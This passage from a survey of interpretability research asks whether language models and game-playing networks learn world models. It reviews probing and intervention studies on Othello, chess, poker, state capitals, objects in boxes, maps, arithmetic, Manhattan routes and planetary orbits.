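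To test whether the network used its representation of player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a direction for skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding this direction raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9 per cent. From an ordinary starting position, adding it raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. If so, the network could play better chess after random moves than it normally did.

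A more recent study of chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), however, concludes that the causal link between the board and the prediction is weak. It tested networks with sequences of legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal prediction. In these cases, the probe's reading of the board was often more accurate than the predicted move. The directions that affected the probe's reading were also almost at right angles to those that affected the move. Training a network to represent the board in addition to predicting moves hardly reduced its mistakes.

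This does not directly contradict Karvonen's results. The probe in the other study read the network's final activations, which the network converts into a move. By then, earlier layers may already have used the board to choose the move, in which case the board information that remains would have little effect. Karvonen's probes were most accurate before the last layer. Even so, the other study shows that a network can contain the right board and still make an illegal move.

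### Conflicting rules in one network

A language model reads text produced in many different ways, so it may need more than one world model. In *MetaOthello* (February 2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato studied a small version of this problem by training single networks on two variants of Othello at once. Each network had the same design as Othello-GPT and trained on 20 million games of each variant, with no label in the input to identify the variant.

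They combined standard Othello with three other games:

| Game | Difference from standard Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Discs start spread out, players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled |

Every network predicted moves almost perfectly in both of its games, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the true probabilities.

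Chawla and colleagues tested whether a network trained on two games represents the board separately for each. They trained a probe on one game and used its directions to edit the network's board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with a probe trained on the second game, even when that game was DelFlank, whose rules are very different. The network had evidently learned one representation of the board and used it for both games.

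The scrambled game gives the clearest evidence that this representation is abstract. The directions for standard Othello and Iago at first seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave only 0.68.

They then fed the network a standard game and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through. The network then predicted the correct moves for Iago almost perfectly. A table of games would need separate entries for the two versions, because a given list of moves means something different in each. The only new information in Iago is the scramble, which takes about 296 bits to describe (log2 of the 64! ways to rename 64 squares), so a network that uses one board for both games doesn't have to learn the rest twice.

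The same moves can produce different boards in standard Othello and NoMidFlip. If a move traps three discs in a line, all three flip in standard Othello, but only the outer two flip in NoMidFlip. Until someone makes a move that is legal in only one of the games, the network has to divide its probability between them. Chawla and colleagues found that the representations of the two games differed most for the squares where the rules were most likely to produce different results.

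They traced the choice between the games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. When the two games' rules differ on a square, the circuit picks out that square and passes on information about which game the moves fit better. To test the circuit, they used sequences that were legal in both games and looked at moves that would be legal in only one. Of the probability the model gave to those moves, 48 per cent went to the ones legal in standard Othello. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. Pushing a neighbouring part of the fifth layer in the same way had no effect.

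The network dealt with DelFlank differently. Of the 20 million random DelFlank games in training, only about 19 games would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, it treated them as standard Othello, and the DelFlank probe was only 67 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent for the standard probe. The network did not keep track of the DelFlank board in these sequences because it would hardly ever need to, so a world model may also be missing in other cases that are rare in the training data.

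Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, always on equal numbers of games from two variants. They don't know whether a network would still use the same internal board for every variant if it were trained on dozens of them, or if one variant were much rarer than another.

### Hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good predictor has to represent probabilities instead of a single state. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones.

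They probed the network for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, and for the player's equity, or chance of winning. Rank follows directly from the cards, and a linear probe identified it with about 80 per cent accuracy and a two-layer probe with about 98 per cent. Equity also depends on unrevealed cards. The two-layer probe's estimates of it had a correlation of 0.59 with equity calculated from simulations, so they accounted for about 35 per cent of its variation.

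Kamel and colleagues interpret this as a representation of the network's uncertainty about the game, but the evidence is much weaker than in Othello. They did not edit the activations, so the network may not use the information. Both quantities were also easiest to read in the earliest layers, where the activations are closest to the input, so the two-layer probe itself might be detecting that two cards have the same value. The evidence would be stronger if the same probe failed on the cards alone, which is Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for calling a world model learned. The study also had too few straights and flushes to test whether the network represented rarer hands.

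### Detecting illegal moves

A probe that reads the board correctly after each move doesn't show how the network gets from one board to the next. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues studied this in Othello-GPT. They found 1,000 positions in which a move flipped exactly one disc, and compared each move with another legal move that left that disc alone. Their probe closely tracked whether the disc had flipped. On average, the choice of move changed the probe's odds for the disc's colour by a factor of more than a million.

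They also inserted illegal moves into games to see how the activations changed. A move was illegal if the square was full, if it trapped no discs, or if it would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. A second probe sorted moves into four classes, legal and the three kinds of illegal move, with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

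The probes needed labelled examples of illegal moves, so Cao and colleagues looked for a way to detect illegal moves without labels. They measured how much the activations changed from one move to the next, and found that the changes around an illegal move tended to be unusually small. A score based on this picked out the illegal move from a pair of one legal and one illegal move 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The supervised probe managed 94 per cent on the same kind of comparison.

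First rewriting the activations with a sparse autoencoder raised the score to 75 per cent. This type of network represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The method was better at detecting moves that trapped no pieces than moves onto an occupied square, although occupied squares are much easier to define. The activations for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily.

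These results could mean that the network represents the rules, or only that it reacts to unfamiliar sequences, since its training games contained no illegal moves. The probe that separated the three kinds of illegal move is some evidence against the second explanation. To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers would have to change the information inside the network and see what it does next. Cao and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

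## Evidence from models trained on ordinary text

In Othello, researchers can work out the true state of the board after any move and the legal moves after any edit. Nobody has a complete record of the world behind a news story or a forum post, so researchers who study general language models pick small areas where they know the truth, such as which city is the capital of a state, what is in a box, or where a town lies on the map.

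Training on ordinary text also makes the results harder to interpret. A list of Othello moves never gives the colour of a disc, so Othello-GPT had to compute it from the moves. Text on the internet, however, states many times that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a good compressor should store that. A model trained on ordinary text is therefore certain to store some answers, and the experiments have to show that it also builds something from them.

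### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic ran one such experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it released in October 2024. When the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that a model that only repeats its training data could do this if it had seen the same question in training and stored it with its answer, without any connection between Dallas, Texas and Austin.

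*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that roughly reproduces the model's computation using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most. One feature was active on both the word "capitals" and a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province.

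They then traced how the active features influenced one another in the Dallas prompt, and grouped related features by hand. The features for Dallas activated a group of features for Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The word "capital" activated another group of features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups raised the probability of "Austin".

These results describe the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked them by changing activations in Claude itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting each feature to minus twice its normal value. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features stopped activating and the model's top answers were the capitals of other states, Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, its most likely answer was "Texas".

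The main test was a swap. The researchers ran the model on the same question about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and went back to the Dallas prompt. There they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 97 per cent. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength of the new features | New answer | Probability (%) |
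|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97 |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78 |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92 |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66 |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93 |

A stored question-answer pair would not behave like this, because it maps the whole question directly to "Austin", with no intermediate step representing Texas that could be replaced.

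One weakness of the swap is that "Sacramento" is also the model's answer to the Oakland question, so the inserted activations might have carried the key to that question's entry, as in the example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. This is unlikely for two reasons. The features for Dallas stayed at about their normal strength during the swap, so the model was not simply processing the Oakland question. The suppression tests also show that the state and the request for a capital are separate, because removing one leaves the other. A cleaner test would take the California features from a prompt unrelated to capitals.

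Splitting the question in two also saves space. Suppose a model must answer ten questions about the state containing each of 1,000 cities. Storing every answer separately takes 10,000 entries. Storing each city's state, plus ten facts about each of 50 states, takes 1,500. But both steps could still be lookups, and the experiment's result is closer to a set of linked facts than to a working model of how something behaves.

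The researchers also found a direct route from the features for Dallas to those for saying "Austin", so some of the answer comes from an association between the two cities, alongside the two-step route. Anthropic's summary omits the direct route and says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mixtures are normal, and that the useful question is which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task.

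The swap does not measure how much the direct route contributes. Setting the Texas features to minus twice their normal value does more than remove them, and may have suppressed "Austin" more than removal alone would. The eightfold strengths in the table are also far from normal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for a country or an empire fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles American states.

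"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas case shows that a language model can use an intermediate fact to reach an answer, but not how often this happens.

An internal state can also affect the output without representing anything about the world. When the same model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". A table keyed on the last few words would have nothing to suppress at that point, but the feature represented a word the model was going to write, not a fact about rabbits. The researchers found such planned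 words in about half the poems they examined.

### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Dallas is always in Texas, but whether a kettle is on can change from one sentence to the next, and a model of the situation has to change with it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for representations of such changing states. They gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted setting, and found that probes could read the resulting state of the objects from its activations. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, the probes were much better than chance but far from perfect, so the model may have combined a world model with local rules.

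A more recent study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of how this tracking works. It used short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in the boxes, then describes some changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 or moving an apple from one box to another. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters.

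If the model updated a record of all the boxes as it read, a probe should be able to find every object's location at the end of the text. Tang and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of 100 possible objects to predict which box, if any, held that object. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Probes trained only to predict whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Other probes could easily detect whether the text had mentioned an object.

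The researchers conclude that the model collects what it needs when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record. It also doesn't seem to work through the changes in order at that point, since probes for the box's earlier contents did not do best in earlier layers.

A failed probe is, by itself, weak evidence that the model has no record of the boxes. Linear probes at first missed the board in Othello-GPT, and these probes could be missing such a record too. The successful probes may not have found an emergent world model, because they read the box's contents from the last token before the answer and may only be detecting what the model is about to output.

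Interventions gave firmer evidence. When a text puts a new object into a box, the model retrieves the object from the prompt, which serves as a lookup table. It passes along the position of the relevant phrase and then copies the object from there. Tang and colleagues showed this by inserting activations from a second text, which had different objects and its phrases in a different order. The model then named the objects from the original text that were in the positions where the second text had its answers.

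The model handles removal more crudely. At the name of a removed object, the activations contain what the researchers call a remove tag, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. When they erased the tag, the model named the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box's number had no effect, although a probe could read it even more accurately there. The tag the model uses therefore marks the object as removed without specifying the box. In the original texts, no two boxes hold the same kind of object, so this shortcut always gives the right answer.

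It should fail in texts where the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three such cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object. The last column shows how often erasing the tag, at whichever layer worked best, restored the object in the smaller model.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Restored in CodeLlama-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
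| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 |

The example with the two pills is unambiguous, though a person might take the hat example for a writing mistake. The models have a local rule that gives the same answers as a record of the boxes as long as every object is unique. The larger model makes fewer of these mistakes and hardly ever loses the peach. Both models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The result still shows that tests of behaviour can mislead, because correct answers to the original texts would have suggested that the models knew which box each object had left.

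The contrast with Othello-GPT plausibly comes from the difference between the tasks. Any disc can affect which moves are legal, so that network needs the whole board at every turn. A text about boxes names every object, and the question is about only one box, so a model can look back for the relevant phrases when it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues suspect that these explicit mentions leave a model with little need to keep its own record. Similarly, a model that correctly continues a story about a kettle may be using the sentence in which it was switched on, without having tracked the kettle in between.

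### Maps of space and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal model of the world. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86 per cent for places in the United States but only 36 per cent for places within New York City. Other probes recovered the years in which historical figures died and the release dates of songs, films and books.

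If the model represented only which country each place is in, a linear probe could still learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map in the model, and acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

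A more basic difficulty is that text already contains a rough map. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so one can partly infer where places are from how often their names occur near each other. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not yet count the Llama maps as learned.

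Gurnee and Tegmark anticipate this objection and answer that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. How much the network adds can be measured by fitting the same kind of map to word counts for the same places. A map that comes straight from word counts could still help a model predict text, but it would be poor evidence that the network had learned anything beyond those counts.

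A model could contain the map without using it. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose activity follows latitude and longitude or dates, and whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They also switched off or altered some of these neurons, and they consider the evidence from the neurons strong support for the view that the model uses the features.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the internal map of city locations in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of" and used a probe to shift the activations for the city's name. Shifting them closer to the city's true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while shifting them away reduced accuracy almost to zero.

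Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the model was already doing about as well as it could. But the drop could also have a simpler cause. Eighty steps, each in the direction that most increases the probe's error, may take the activations far outside their normal range, where a network can fail for reasons unrelated to geography.

Moving a city to another real location is a better test, because the change should produce a specific new answer. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations for Tokyo until the probe placed it at Buenos Aires. They then fed the result to a separate classifier trained to identify a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

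In Othello, similar edits almost always changed the network's list of moves to fit the new board. The map in GPT-Neo has some influence on the country it names, but the answer evidently comes mostly from other information. This is unsurprising, because the model can answer using a stored link between Tokyo and Japan, without coordinates. Questions about distance or direction would be a fairer test of a map.

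### Information that a model represents but does not use

In the September 2026 study *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao gave models a false claim and then asked about it. For example, a prompt might say that the grass is definitely purple, or that there is an unverified rumour that it is purple, and then ask what colour the grass is. A model answers "green" if it relies on stored facts and "purple" if it goes along with the prompt. The models followed confident claims much more often than rumours.

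The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represents a claim's authority. They derived it from prompts in which the claim was true, so that it could not simply reflect a conflict between text and memory. Then they paired each prompt that stated a false claim confidently with one that presented the same claim as a rumour, and swapped their activations along that direction at eight layers. This made the models less likely to follow the confident claims and more likely to follow the rumours. The gap between the two shrank by 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping activations along random directions had almost no effect.

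These percentages can overstate how much of the effect the direction carries. In an invented example, a model follows 90 per cent of confident claims and 10 per cent of rumours, and the exchange changes these rates to 63 and 37. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 26, a reduction of 68 per cent. If the direction carried the whole effect of authority, the exchange would have swapped the two rates and reversed the gap, a change of 160 points rather than 54. By that stricter standard, the direction accounts for about a third of the effect in Qwen, and much of the effect travels by other routes.

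The direction was far less useful on other subjects. When Shih and colleagues asked Qwen what objects are made of, exchanging activations along the colour direction closed only 9 per cent of the gap, compared with 57 per cent for a direction derived from the materials questions. Inserting values from colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68 per cent. The strength of the signal therefore transferred between subjects, but its direction in the activations mostly did not.

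The separation was clearest for facts about American states and facts about countries. A direction estimated from one set of facts was tested on pairs of prompts from the other, one with a confident claim and one with a rumour, and ranked them correctly at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Authority also changed how often the model followed the claim, by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 for states. But when the researchers exchanged activations along the direction estimated from the other set, at each of the model's 28 layers, the largest effect on its choices was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

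Part of this contrast may come from the method. The researchers edited one layer at a time for states and countries, but eight layers in the colour experiment, where they had found that editing a single layer has less effect. They leave repeated edits for states and countries to future work. Even so, the imported direction mattered much less than the probe's near-perfect score would suggest. The same caution about probe scores applies to a map of the world that a probe can read from Llama 2.

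### Local world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the term "local world model" for a representation that meets their definition only in some situations. Their example is the 2021 work by Li, Nye and Andreas, whose model had extra training on the kind of text it was tested on. There was no evidence that the representation explained the model's output on text about other subjects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

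The experiments on ordinary text fit that expectation, though some fall short of it. The remove tag describes the boxes correctly only while every object is unique, and the direction for authority loses most of its effect between colours and materials. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that their maps are part of a more comprehensive model that language models use for prediction, but say they have not shown this. The Dallas experiment also does not show whether the features for Texas are connected to a map on which Dallas lies north of Austin.

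## Models built from many local rules, and gaps in their maps

A network with neither a complete table nor a general procedure can still predict well if it has learned enough local rules. Each rule is right only in certain cases, but thousands together may cover almost everything in the training data. Unlike a table of training examples, such a network would also get many new inputs right. It would fail where too few of its rules applied, or where the wrong ones outweighed the right ones.

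For instance, a network might solve 226 − 68 with one rule that puts the answer between 150 and 180, another that makes it end in 8, and a third that puts it below 165. No single rule gives the answer, but only 158 satisfies all three.

### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found rules of this kind in four language models. They mainly studied the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". They kept all the numbers, including the answers, between 0 and 1,000 because the model represents each of these as a single token. They used only problems the model answered correctly.

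They first swapped activations between problems to find the parts of the network that matter. A few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, bring the numbers and the operation to the last position. The second half of the network then produces the answer there. In each of those later layers, the model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, to answer correctly.

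Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within a certain range, and passed this on to later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since a neuron's activity had to overlap with the rule's cases by only 60 per cent.

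Nikankin and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one rule at a time and compared problems the rule covered with problems it did not. They concluded that the combined rules account for most of the model's accuracy. The rules were already the main mechanism early in training and gradually approached their final form. In the small network that learned addition modulo 113, by contrast, a general rule replaced stored answers.

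Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a small lookup table with an estimate. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, the model works out 36 + 59 in several ways at once. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, and a third finds that it ends in 95, so 95 is the only answer consistent with all three.

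Like the table in Levesque's Book B, a table of final digits needs only 100 entries. Book B carries digits, whereas Claude relies partly on an estimate of the answer's rough size. Carrying extends more easily to longer numbers, because the estimate has to become more precise as the numbers grow. But these experiments covered only answers that a model gives immediately, and a model that writes out its working could use a different method.

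### Rules inside Othello-GPT

The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board showed that the network uses the board, but not how it computes the board or finds legal moves from it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, presents evidence that the network does both with local rules.

One rule in the first two layers concerns the fourth row of the board. If the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc placed at the edge tends to trap the discs next to it, but it can be wrong if the move trapped discs in some other direction. In that case, the network settles on the right colours only in later layers. Its estimates for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if it is adding up many unreliable rules.

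To find legal moves, the network has to recognise lines of the opponent's discs that end in one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on an Othello board, counting each starting square, direction and length separately. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to patterns making one particular move legal. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh of the network's eight layers detected 75.2 per cent of the patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6 per cent by a slightly looser standard.

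Switching off these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers had a small effect, lowering the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 points, so the neurons there evidently make their moves less likely. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

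They also found "clock neurons", which respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game, so the move number helps predict legal moves without tracking the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact general procedure, but thought a collection of independent rules was more likely.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, at most four questions deep. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45 per cent). When the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with their trees,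 the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its accuracy dropped sharply.

They then tested whether the neurons respond to the patterns their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal, found the neurons for that pattern and set them to zero. They compared positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal with positions where only a different pattern did.

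| Effect on the move's probability | Chosen pattern | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Average fall, 48 outer squares (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares (% of positions) | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares (% of positions) | 7.7 | 0.76 |

The effect was stronger for the chosen pattern, so the trees describe something real. But the move usually kept much of its probability, which means the network has other ways to find it. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that track flipped discs from move to move without using rules of this kind. Trees with only four levels would also miss rules with many conditions.

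Rules like these do not replace the internal board. The trees test which squares are "mine", "yours" or empty, and trees worked about equally well when the researchers gave them the board read from the network's own activations. A neuron that detects a line of discs in the board is one way the network uses its world model.

The network may also use local rules to compute the board. A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that a Transformer can hardly do it any other way. A person following a game updates a finished board after every move. The network also needs the discs' earlier colours to work out which ones have just flipped, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for earlier moves. If the network finishes the previous board at the sixth layer, that board is too late to help compute the next one at the same layer. The network therefore has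 to work from unfinished boards, which are only probably right, and correct them as it goes.

### How long a set of rules is

A set of local rules can be much shorter than a lookup table but still longer than a general procedure. The table gives rough estimates, in bits, for two of the tasks.

| Task | Complete table | Local rules | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers with a sum of at most 1,000 | 5 million | 160,000 | 1,000 |
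| Finding the legal moves on an Othello board | 6 × 10^29 | 12,400 | 2,000 |

The table of sums has about 500,000 entries of ten bits each. The estimate for the rules uses 50 bits for each of the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified, enough for a simple condition and the strength of its effect. The Othello table has about 10^28 positions of 60 bits each. Each of the 1,036 Othello patterns takes 12 bits: six for the square, three for direction and three for length. The figures for the general procedures are guesses at the length of a short program.

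The rules for Othello would fit into a network many thousands of times smaller than Othello-GPT. Llama 3's size does not rule out a complete lookup table for small sums. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold more than 5,000 copies of that table, although it also has much else to store.

Minimum description length would favour the general procedure for both tasks, because it is shorter and makes no mistakes. But the estimate assumes a programming language with loops, such as Python, in which a program can state a check once and repeat it for every square. The reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a Transformer, which cannot loop within a single run, would need a separate copy of the check for each square, so a general rule might take up no less space in the network than a list of patterns.

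### Two tests for a coherent map

A network that relies on local rules may have gaps that ordinary tests miss. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a simplified version of Connect Four to show how badly such tests can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that records nothing about it and always gives the seven columns equal probability will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

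The researchers therefore devised two tests that use longer continuations. Both treat the world as a set of states with rules for moving between them. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

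Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and they took starting points and destinations from records of taxi rides. Each training sequence listed the start, the destination and then a series of directions such as "north" or "east". The researchers made one set of the shortest routes, one set of routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one set of random walks.

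All three networks gave valid routes for at least 96 per cent of new pairs of places. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97 per cent of the time. The next table gives other test results as percentages. For detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, and checked whether it still reached the destination.

| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest with varied streets | Random walks |
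|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression test | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction test (share of differences found) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid route, detours at 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid route, detours at 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid route, detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random walks. Their method used real streets wherever the routes allowed, but the map still needed streets that do not exist, including some that ran in a different direction from their label and some that would have to pass over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan, which suggests that the network's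 mistakes were not just occasional random departures from a correct map.

The compression test is very strict. Two sequences that lead to the same state have the same valid continuations, so the network fails on that pair if it allows even one continuation after one sequence but not after the other. It could fail by giving some turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after one sequence and 0.9 per cent after the other. The distinction test has another problem when the training data contain only shortest routes. A network that predicted those routes perfectly would give legal but roundabout turns almost no probability, and the test would count them as turns the network rules out.

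Neither problem explains why the networks trained on shortest routes failed after detours. A network that tracked its position on a map could have planned a new route from wherever it was. These networks seem to have learned rules for familiar routes, and one unexpected turn often put them in a situation the rules didn't cover.

The network trained on random walks, by contrast, does have a map, though the map contains errors. The network distinguished different places almost perfectly, and it reached its destination 97 per cent of the time even when half its turns were detours. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's proposed definition requires a world model to match the world only approximately, and Vafa and colleagues' results do not show that this network fails to meet it.

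Othello gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li, Hopkins and their colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed immediately after detours. Random games and random walks reach the same states through many different sequences, so a network trained on them benefits more from learning what those sequences have in common.

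Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 21 per cent on the compression test. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often allowed different further clues after one set than after the other. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a model can do very well at a task and still be very inconsistent.

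### Predicting orbits without forces

Planetary motion is a harder test, because the general law is much simpler than the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study by Vafa and others, describes a network that predicts the paths of planets accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, in which a force from the sun determines how a planet's motion changes.

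The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new information. They continued training the network on a few examples of the force on a planet at each point in its path. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples to predict other forces correctly. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions, and the law it found made no physical sense.

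*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that gravitational forces did not appear in the network even after training on 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for the reason in inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn shows how much such a bias can matter, using two systems trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fits curves directly to the planet's position in the sky on each date. It reproduces the observations, including the periods when Mars seems to move backwards, but gives no orbit in space. The second has an elliptical orbit around the sun built into it, so training only has to find the ellipse's properties. It gives an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far the orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, compared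 with modern figures of about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that much of the credit for this belongs to the person who built in the ellipse.

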